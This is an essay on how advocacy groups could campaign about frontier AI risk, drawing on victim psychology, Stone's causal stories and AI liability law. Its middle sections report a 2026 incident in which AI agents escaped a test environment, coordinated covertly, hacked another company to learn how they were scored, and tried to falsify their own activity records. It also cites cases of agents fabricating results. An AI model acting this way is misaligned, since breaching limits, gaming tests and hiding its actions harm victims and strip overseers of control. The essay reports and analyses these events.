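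An earlier experiment by Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, comes closer to the case of AI, because the people asked to give did not know who the victims were. A letter asked them to help Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity, build a house for a needy family. Some people read that the family "has been selected" and others that it "will be selected", but neither version named the family. People gave more when the charity had already chosen. The victims of a future catastrophe are like the family not yet selected, because nothing has determined who they will be.

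Later research has found much weaker support for the idea that people help more when a victim is identified. *The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which explains 0.25% of the variation in how much people help. The effect was reliable mainly under favourable conditions, such as a request for money with a photograph of a single poor child who bore little responsibility for her situation. One of the largest studies included, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004.

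Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the Rokia study and found no effect. They estimated a partial eta squared of 0.000, with an upper limit of 0.003, compared with 0.06 in the original. FORRT's register lists this as the only replication of the original paper, *Sympathy and callousness*, and marks it as failed. A replication of another well-known experiment, in which 1,835 Americans imagined donating to sick children, also found no benefit from names and photographs.

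Maier and his colleagues also reanalysed Lee and Feeley's collection, allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and the average correlation fell to 0.002. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* disputes this figure, arguing that the method can pull a real effect towards zero because it averages several statistical models, some of which assume no effect. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the failed replication, which used new participants.

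Fundraisers have begun to hear about these results. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a VU Amsterdam review, not yet peer reviewed, that lists the identifiable victim effect among the findings that did not hold up. Asking people directly for money did hold up, as did showing donors that their gift was likely to push a campaign past its target. An NGO working on AI risk can ask directly, but it would struggle to show that a $50 gift had made a catastrophe less likely.

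### What the failed results change

Pictures of landmine victims probably raised less money than one would guess, so frontier AI risk may lose fewer donations than expected by having no such pictures. That still does not put it on an equal footing with other causes in fundraising, because nobody has yet been hurt in an AI catastrophe. The experiments compared a named child with millions of unnamed ones, all of whom were already hungry, so they did not test appeals on behalf of people who have not yet been harmed.

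Erlandsson's research, ten studies with 9,187 participants, suggests that the lack of present victims matters more than the lack of identified ones. Participants judging medical projects did not prefer saving one identified patient to saving three unidentified ones, but they did prefer a project that would start at once and save four people to one that would start a year later and save six. The later patients were certain to need help, whereas victims of an AI catastrophe may be more than a year away and may never exist.

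The number of victims may also count against AI risk. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, suggests that people give less help to larger groups than to smaller ones. The VU Amsterdam reviewers warn, however, that meta-analyses of published studies tend to overstate effects.

These experiments are indirect evidence about NGOs. A student deciding what to do with $5 takes a few minutes and does not have to justify the choice to anyone, whereas an NGO official reads reports, has to persuade colleagues and funders, and may take months to choose a campaign. If Small and her colleagues were right that careful thought weakens the effect of a named victim, officials should be less affected than donors. They might still look for identifiable victims because they believe donors and journalists want them, and they could go on believing this long after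 psychologists had stopped. They also need victims for purposes these experiments did not study, such as proving that an abuse took place or bringing a case to court.

### Can a danger to everyone widen the coalition?

Advocates of work on AI risk can answer much of this by pointing out that a danger to everyone gives everyone a reason to join. Landmine campaigners had to ask people in safe countries to care about strangers, whereas an AI campaign can appeal to self-interest and to parents' concern for their children. Potential victims are also alive, so they don't need an NGO to speak for them. One of Bliss's interviewees called the effort to prevent extinction "the most inclusive movement, because it's trying to preserve everything".

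People sometimes protest against a danger that has not harmed them. In June 1982, as many as a million people rallied against nuclear weapons in New York, though hardly any of them had ever been hurt by one. But they knew what had happened to Hiroshima, so they didn't need to be persuaded that the bomb worked.

The movement Bliss studied had broad aims but a much narrower membership. Most of it belonged to effective altruism, a community that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. In a 2020 survey of that community, about 70 percent of respondents were men, 76 percent identified only as white, and the median age was 27. Interviewees who worked on international policy found some diplomats from poorer countries resistant, partly because the proposals drew attention away from the diplomats' own people's present problems and partly because they distrusted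 the rich countries where the theories came from. AI has become far more prominent since the survey, so the coalition may well have broadened. But the diplomats' objection about priorities could remain, because people can easily put their own problems ahead of a danger everyone shares.

This resistance can change. One of Bliss's interviewees ran an eleven-week fellowship for about sixty law students in Nairobi. Some at first found concern for the distant future "almost ridiculous" beside poverty, hunger and corruption. By the end, his survey found that they rated people in the far future as the cause most deserving of concern. But the students had joined a fellowship on the subject, and the man who ran the survey had also taught them. Even if the result is accurate, the change took eleven weeks of teaching, which no campaign can give the public.

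Potential victims of frontier AI can speak for themselves, but they can say only that they are afraid, that nobody asked their permission and that they want the companies to stop. These are legitimate political demands, and they can move a government if enough people make them. They are not testimony, however, because a company can always find other potential victims, with the same standing to speak, who are not afraid. A company could not have rebutted a landmine survivor's account by finding a farmer who had not been injured.

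## Is there a short causal chain and a clear culprit?

An NGO with no injured person to present can still try to explain who is putting people in danger, and how. An incident in July 2026 gave campaigners some material for this. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of a test environment at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They broke into the computers of Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. But no account of the attack mentions a physical injury, and experts still dispute the steps that would lead from such an incident to a catastrophe.

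### Causal stories

In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (2022, first published in 1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that people fight over the cause of a problem because the cause determines who has to change. She classified these causal stories by whether someone acted deliberately and whether anyone intended the harm. The examples in the table are illustrative.

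| Kind of story | Did someone act deliberately? | Did anyone intend the harm? | Familiar example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Yes | Yes | An army shells a village | An attacker uses AI to help make a biological weapon |
| Inadvertent | Yes | No | A factory stores chemicals carelessly and poisons a well | A company tests dangerous agents without watching them properly |
| Mechanical | No, a machine or a person acting like one did it | Yes | A mine explodes under a soldier, as its makers designed it to | An agent carries out a break-in that its user ordered |
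| Accidental | No | No | An earthquake | An AI system "goes rogue" |

Campaigners try to show that a problem isn't an accident. People who hear about an earthquake send blankets, but they don't demand that anyone behave differently. Campaigners can condemn someone for causing harm on purpose or fault them for negligence, which Stone counts as inadvertent. Stone also observed that complicated explanations do badly in politics, because a problem with many causes offers no single place to apply pressure.

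The line between intent and carelessness is not fixed. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook's summary of Stone's scheme, lists companies that chose higher profits over controlling pollution as an example of intentional causes. Few of those companies can have wanted to pollute rivers, but they knew about the harm and went ahead, which many people think is nearly as bad as intending it. Stone describes how the idea of a "calculated risk" helps campaigners, since a firm that knew the odds can't easily call the result an accident. AI companies are unusually exposed to the charge that they knew the risks and went ahead, because they have published many warnings about their own products.

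### Three chains, link by link

Written out in full, a landmine injury takes about as many steps as an AI catastrophe.

| Link | Landmine injury | AI-assisted biological attack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Observed:** an army or militia obtains mines | **Observed:** someone wants to kill many people with a disease | **Observed:** a company builds agents that can break into computers |
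| 2 | **Observed:** a soldier lays one | **Disputed:** an AI system gives that person help they could not easily have found elsewhere | **Observed:** the agents do something the company did not want |
| 3 | **Observed:** the mine stays in the ground after the fighting | **Disputed:** the help gets them through laboratory work that would otherwise have defeated them | **Observed:** the company fails to notice for days |
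| 4 | **Observed:** a farmer steps on it | **Not observed with AI's help:** they obtain materials and make a dangerous germ | **Not observed, and disputed:** the agents get beyond anyone's power to stop them |
| 5 | **Observed:** the explosion takes off the farmer's leg | **Not observed:** the attack kills people on a catastrophic scale | **Not observed, and disputed:** huge numbers of people die, or people lose control for good |

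The landmine chain seems short because people accept every step in it. A campaigner can mention the soldier who laid the mine and the farmer it injured, and the audience will fill in the rest. She would have to explain to the same audience how a chatbot could lead to a pandemic.

The first link of the biological chain, people who want to spread disease, has a precedent. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, had earlier tried to do this and failed. Its failure suggests that the laboratory work is hard, even for a group with money and trained scientists.

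### Why long chains are easy to contest

**Illustration, with invented numbers.** Suppose that a chain has five links, and that each has an 80 percent chance of holding if all the earlier ones have held. The chance that the whole chain holds is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33, or 33 percent.

If each link has an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that the whole chain holds is 64 percent after two links, 51 after three, 41 after four and 33 after five. Someone who finds every step likely should therefore still think that the whole sequence will probably not happen. The campaigner has to defend all five links, and a critic who persuades the audience that just one deserves 40 percent instead of 80 cuts the total to 16. Every link in the landmine chain has already happened, so adding more links doesn't weaken that campaign's case.

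None of this shows that a risk is small enough to ignore. A 33 percent chance of mass death would be appalling, and so would a 1 percent chance. There may also be several routes to the same disaster. If three independent chains each had a 33 percent chance of leading to it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 70 percent. Real chains overlap, though, so someone who doubts that AI systems will become very capable will doubt all of them. A campaign that adds a second route to its case also has another five links to explain.

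The number of links also depends partly on how people choose to describe the chain. An opponent can divide "they make a dangerous germ" into six stages and invite people to doubt each one. This should not change the overall probability, since each stage should get a higher probability than the undivided step, but few people will make that correction in a public argument.

### Does AI get novices through the laboratory work?

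Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested a disputed link in the causal chain, whether chatbots help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people from around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that is not known to cause disease.

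The main outcome was whether people finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI finished them (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not significant (P = 0.759).

With only nine successes in total, the trial was unlikely to detect a difference unless it was very large. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. The results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers later calculated that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

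The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69 percent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range was 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with chatbots found them less useful by the end than near the start, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

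The trial tested mid-2025 models, and their makers have since released much more capable ones. It ran with the companies' safety filters off, so it measured what the models could do rather than what an ordinary user would have got from them. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find. They warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Because the participants were novices, the result is also weak evidence about what a trained biologist with bad intentions could do.

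Both sides can quote this study, but companies can do so more easily. A company can say in one sentence that novices with AI did no better than novices without it, while a campaigner who replies has to explain statistical power and why newer models may differ. Better trials could narrow the dispute about laboratory skills, but no researcher can ever test the last link in the chain. The biological chain is a poor fit by the cut-offs set out earlier, because at least one necessary step has never happened.

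### How far the July attack went

Sceptics have had good reason to complain about how some scholars write about loss of control. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. A considerable share tied loss of control to machines gaining consciousness, self-awareness or similar inner states, which are very hard to observe from outside. An NGO that repeated such claims would risk its reputation for accuracy.

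But Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, almost two years before the attack on Hugging Face. They also left out the blogs, books and commentaries where much of this debate takes place. Describing the events of July 2026 does not require deciding whether the agents were conscious.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest outside account of what the agents did. The investigators worked for METR and Redwood Research, which study the behaviour and risks of AI systems. OpenAI had set the agents a cybersecurity test in which some tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files about how to pass anyway. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out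 how the automatic scoring worked. Agents' written reasoning shows they joined even after noting that the attack was outside their task. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. They relied heavily on AI tools to read the enormous transcripts, and they say these tools were often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free computing credits worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places they marked.

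OpenAI's failure to notice what its agents were doing is as important for a campaign as anything the agents did. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, and three days later found evidence that its own agents had done it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds, from OpenAI's technical report, that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were getting out of their test environments.

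The first three links in the loss-of-control chain have now happened, but the fourth has not. OpenAI had started the agents' runs, and the attack wound down after many of those runs ended on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many stopped then. A sceptic can say that the agents were cheating on a test and never tried to keep themselves going. A campaigner can reply that OpenAI did not stop the attack, which faded before anyone there knew about it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called it "a major warning shot" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and thought it might be the last.

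The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which leading companies' agents defied a user's wishes, escaped from a test or made up results. Some were much milder than an attack on another company, so the count is better evidence that agents often disobey than that a catastrophe is near.

Loss of control still scores poorly on the causal chain, for the same reason as the biological attack. But campaigners can now point to an actual event, with a date, for the part of the story that used to sound most like fiction.

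### Whom can a campaign blame?

In a biological attack, the attacker is the obvious culprit, but an NGO can't campaign against him effectively. Nobody knows who he is beforehand, and a boycott won't deter someone prepared to kill thousands of people. The NGO would have to target the company whose AI system helped him, and the company would blame the attacker. Landmine campaigners could target the states behind a weapon that has hardly any use besides injuring people, but the AI system that helped the attacker also helps students with their biology homework.

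After a loss of control, people may be tempted to blame the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) encourages this by describing models that "circumvented controls" while "operating under reduced safeguards", a phrase that omits who had reduced them. Stone classed machines that run amok as accidental causes, along with the weather. If an audience accepts that story, NGOs have nobody to shame.

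In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction and alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta is recasting an accident as negligence, a shift Stone described. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that no court has yet tested the allegations.

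Campaigners worried about catastrophe may find this version of the story too mild. If OpenAI was merely careless, it could respond with better test environments and more monitoring, and keep building more capable systems. Many of these campaigners fear that no company knows how to control such systems reliably. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security alone will solve this. If the campaigners are right, the company is at fault for building the systems at all, not just for containing them badly. Carelessness is much easier to prove, but correcting it would require much less of the company.

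Either way, the developer is the most usable culprit. It is famous, runs the tests and can change them. Others besides Bonta have already chosen it. A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group asked the court to stop those agents from hacking again, and OpenAI called the suit without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Developers' legal duties are a separate matter, but the suit shows that an advocacy group considers the story simple enough to take to a judge.

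Accusers can also oversimplify the story. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the July incident as beginning when OpenAI "released" an experimental model. Yet OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. "Released" suggests a faulty product, which everyone understands, but the danger arose while the company was still testing. OpenAI could easily correct a human rights organisation that made the same mistake.

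Hugging Face, the victim, has been less accusing than the states. In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. It is harder to campaign against a company when the victim forgives it within a week. Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to the police or another law enforcement body, before anyone knew who was responsible. It says the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets.

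The reaction in Australia was angrier. On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August but told the government only on 10 September, by email to a publicly available address. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney and apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He called the breach accidental and "not super sophisticated", and OpenAI maintained that its model had not reached any personal health records.

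In this case, the model's conduct mattered less than OpenAI's delay in reporting it. Kwon could describe the access as an accident, but people at OpenAI had known about it for weeks without telling the government, and he told the inquiry that the company's response was "not good enough". The delay is also more useful to campaigners, because anyone can understand it without knowing what an AI agent is.

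Neither incident physically injured anyone. The harm was unauthorised access to data, the cost of dealing with it and considerable alarm. By contrast, the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm its chatbot allegedly did to children and adults.

#### Rivals and governments

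OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. METR has listed incidents from several developers, which suggests that he has a point. Meta attributed breaches to a testing partner's misconfiguration, which shifts blame from the company to a contractor. An NGO could accuse the whole industry, but a boycott or a lawsuit usually needs a particular firm as its target.

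Each company can also argue in its defence that if it stopped, a less careful rival would build the same thing. This may be true, and it is a serious argument against asking one firm to give up its most capable systems, but it is a weaker excuse for failing to watch a test. Competition explains why a company might hurry, but in Bonta's complaint the hurry is itself the fault.

OpenAI's leaders have also suggested that safety is a job for society as a whole. According to the Los Angeles Times, chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki compared AI safeguards to the road improvements, seat belts and traffic laws that made cars safe enough for widespread use. The history of car safety doesn't fully support their view, because seat belt rules came partly from a shift in blame from drivers to cars. Until the 1960s, manufacturers liked to blame accidents on bad drivers, and Ralph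 Nader became famous by arguing that the cars themselves were dangerous.

Campaigns could target governments, as they did Switzerland over its emissions, because governments could restrain all the companies at once. But governments have reasons both to restrain AI companies and to want their investment. California is suing a company in an industry that brought the state $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, by one count cited in the Los Angeles Times. Half of that money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and it helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Australia has set up a taskforce on the breaches and is considering more regulation, but it still hopes American AI companies will invest there. A campaign could accuse either government of putting money before safety, but the accusation would be that the government failed to prevent harm, which adds another step to the causal chain.

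Misuse and loss of control each have only a partly clear culprit, for different reasons. In misuse, the developer has a serious case for blaming the attacker. In loss of control, the Hugging Face attack by itself would fit well, because a named company ran the test and could have run it differently. But nobody can say whose system would cause the catastrophe a campaign wants to prevent, and every company can say that it would rather not be racing.

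### When the accused agrees with the warning

Companies that deny a danger give campaigners something to expose. For decades, tobacco firms publicly disputed that smoking caused cancer, though their own scientists knew it did, and the firms were badly damaged when their internal documents became public. Leading AI companies have already admitted many of the dangers of their technology, which leaves campaigners less to expose.

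The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" argued for slower development, as did Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, posted "Dario is right". But ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary.

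These statements are valuable evidence of what the companies knew. Bonta's complaint relies on this kind of material. He alleges that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and he quotes current and former employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". After publishing so many warnings, OpenAI can hardly claim that an attack by its own agents was unforeseeable, so such an attack fits Stone's category of calculated risk.

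The statements also help with the disputed links. A campaigner without a technical background can say that people who build agents think they could one day escape human control, without having to prove it herself. Sceptics reply that a company advertises its product's power by calling it dangerous. One critic quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* accused OpenAI of being "completely reckless" with its models and then using the incident for marketing. If the public comes to see the warnings as marketing, NGOs that repeat them will look gullible.

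A company is harder to shame when it has already agreed with a campaign's demand. Campaigns get much of their press coverage from conflict, and there is little conflict when an NGO demands that companies report breaches and Kwon tells a parliamentary inquiry that his company would support making such reporting mandatory. The campaign then has to show that the company doesn't mean it, which requires following its technical commitments over months.

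The companies have mostly admitted that their work is dangerous, not that they are at fault. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and wrote in the same passage that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", which describes the danger without mentioning anyone at OpenAI. Amodei's essay spreads responsibility to others. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators on its own, and OpenAI promised to match it, but the two proposals that would do most to slow development depend on rivals and governments. The endorsements therefore make the causal chain easier to defend but don't make the culprit any clearer.

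Using companies' admissions against them may discourage them from disclosing more. Wijk and colleagues worried that their report might make developers less willing to invite outsiders to investigate the next incident, and they write that this affected some of their wording. OpenAI may already be holding back. Bonta alleges that the company told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and International Business Times UK reports that, according to the complaint, it had made only 27 such incidents public. The incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks, but the gap between the two figures suggests that campaigners can't count on companies to keep supplying the evidence.

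An NGO would probably do better to focus on conduct that a company controls by itself. For example, no rival stopped OpenAI from telling Australia about the Medicare breach in August.

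## Is there an existing law that campaigners can invoke?

To invoke a law, campaigners need a rule, someone who is breaking it, and a court or official body willing to hear the complaint. For a catastrophe that has not happened, human rights law, the law of war, liability law and the new statutes on frontier AI each provide only some of these.

### The right to life

Human rights law comes closest to treating danger itself as a wrong. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, obliges governments to protect the right to life. The Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts, monitors whether they do. In its 2018 General Comment 36, the committee said that governments must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies, and that a government can violate the right even if nobody dies.

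A campaign could therefore make a serious argument that the United States is failing to restrain companies whose own executives describe a threat to life. The government would reply that General Comment 36 requires only reasonable measures that do not impose a disproportionate burden, and it could dispute how foreseeable the threat is.

The harder problem for a complaint about frontier AI would be getting a ruling. The UN Human Rights Committee hears individuals' complaints only against states that have accepted a separate protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The United States has not accepted the protocol, and China has signed the covenant but never ratified it. France and Canada have accepted the protocol, but a complaint against either would concern only a small part of the industry.

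The person complaining must also be a victim. In *Aalbersberg v. the Netherlands* (2006), more than 2,000 Dutch citizens complained that their country's position on nuclear weapons put their lives at risk. The committee declined to consider the merits, because complainants must show that a state has already affected their enjoyment of a right or is about to. The later General Comment 36 is more favorable to claims about future threats, but the victim requirement is in the protocol itself, which the committee can't change.

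In 2022, the UN Human Rights Committee found that Australia had failed to protect a group of Torres Strait Islanders adequately from climate change. The islanders could describe flooded villages and damaged family graves, but the majority based its decision on their home life and culture and found no violation of the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights let an association bring a climate case against Switzerland without showing that its members were individually victims. The court justified this by the special features of climate change, so an AI campaign could not count on the same treatment.

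A weaker option is for NGOs to send evidence to the committee for its periodic reviews of every country that has joined the covenant, including the United States. If the committee criticised a government's handling of frontier AI, campaigners could quote the criticism for years, though the government could ignore it.

*UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's most senior human rights official, told the Human Rights Council in September that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. He described AI that escapes its testing environment as "too powerful" and said his office would approach AI companies directly. He also asked the countries where these companies develop AI to agree on new limits, which suggests that he doesn't think existing human rights law sets them clearly enough.

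### The law of war and the weapons treaties

The rule that landmine campaigners appealed to is part of humanitarian law, which applies only in armed conflict. In peacetime, a company that trains a model in California does not break it, and neither does a cult that tries to make a pathogen.

Humanitarian law would apply if an army used a frontier system in battle. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November that wars had become proving grounds for AI-assisted targeting, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He again asked governments to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. For frontier AI in general, he asked for common baselines and methods of checking risks. Campaigners could support the weapons treaty, but even a ban on all autonomous weapons would not stop a company from building a civilian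 system that nobody could control.

For misuse, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a better candidate than humanitarian law. It applies in peace as well as war, bans the development of biological weapons, and requires each member state to prohibit and prevent that development on its own territory. A campaign could argue that a government fails in this duty if it lets a company release a model that helps people make such a weapon. This would be a clear case of grafting, since it would extend a ban that almost nobody disputes.

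However, the convention has no inspection body, and only a member state can formally complain of a breach. The complaint goes to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. The duty to prevent is also so general that a government can claim its laws against making the germ are enough. For loss of control, campaigners don't have even a treaty like this to invoke, because no weapons treaty covers a system that its makers did not intend as a weapon.

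### Liability law

Someone who sues a company for negligence usually has to prove that its carelessness injured her. Families who sue over chatbot deaths can at least show an injury, but a person who fears that a future model will kill her can't, however careless the developer has been.

American federal courts are strict about lawsuits over injuries that haven't happened yet. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), Amnesty and others challenged a surveillance law because they believed the government was likely to intercept their communications. The Supreme Court dismissed the case, holding that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and that theirs was too speculative. An NGO that sued in federal court over a possible AI catastrophe would meet the same objection, and its threatened injury would depend on a longer chain of events than Amnesty's did.

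Governments have more legal options because public officials can ask a court to remove a hazard before it hurts anyone. California's suit against OpenAI seeks abatement, the traditional remedy for a public nuisance. An NGO could support such a case or press other states to bring one. The NGO would then depend on an elected official's willingness to continue the case, and the official might settle for better test environments.

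European law is making it easier to claim compensation, but claimants must still show damage. From December 2026, a revised EU directive on defective products treats software as a product, so an injured person won't have to prove that its maker was careless. Liability for a catastrophe is less settled. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), policymakers at a meeting in Paris in November promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. Clearer rules might make companies more careful, since they would know what an accident could cost them. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and a catastrophe could do far more damage than that.

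Some campaigners think laws against hacking are a better place to start. AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing European rules and computer-crime laws against developers. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He thinks the threat of prison for chief executives, or fines in the billions, would quickly end their irresponsible conduct.

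Breaking into someone else's computers is already a crime, and the July agents did it, but the main American statute punishes people who gain access intentionally. OpenAI's staff did not order the attack on Hugging Face, and a prosecutor can't charge the agents. Even a conviction would establish only that the company had hacked someone, and campaigners would still have to explain why this made a catastrophe more likely.

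### What the frontier AI statutes require

Legislators have started to write laws for the most capable AI systems, and these laws address danger before anyone is hurt. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

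This definition in itself helps campaigners. A legislature has accepted that both misuse and loss of control are proper subjects for regulation, so campaigners no longer have to argue for that principle from scratch, at least in California.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and comply with a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

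New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which covers actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that could spread widely. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and mitigate the risks.

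| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption of systemic risk |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Any company that puts such a model on the EU market |
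| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | The state attorney general | The state attorney general | The European Commission |

Under SB 53's definitions, the July attack may not count as a "critical safety incident." A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack apparently caused neither. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents did look for ways to falsify records of their actions. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception would probably not apply, since OpenAI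 was testing the agents' hacking skills. But OpenAI could still dispute whether their conduct made a catastrophe materially more likely.

Late amendments to the bill made the injury requirement stricter. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they limited some kinds of incident to those causing actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the bill's duties.

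### Can a campaign denounce a missing report?

A developer that finds its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon can still release the model without breaking SB 53, as long as it publishes the finding accurately and its own framework doesn't rule out the release. The landmine treaty, by contrast, bans mines for every state that joins, even one that honestly reports the damage they do.

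New York came closer to a prohibition. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. The EU's duty to mitigate also goes beyond disclosure, and the Commission can restrict a model or order a company to withdraw it. But officials have to judge whether the company mitigated enough, and only companies that build products on a general-purpose model have a formal right to complain about it, so an NGO can only write to the Commission. The Act's main duties also apply to models on the EU market, so it is doubtful how far they cover an unreleased prototype like the one behind the July attack.

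SB 53 does give campaigners a chance to catch a company lying or breaking its word, either of which is much easier to explain than a risk assessment. For example, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for international prohibitions, notes that OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of models above a critical level of hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. If a company ignored a commitment like this, an NGO could accuse it of breaking the law as well as a promise. However, the company writes the framework and decides what counts as adequate. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

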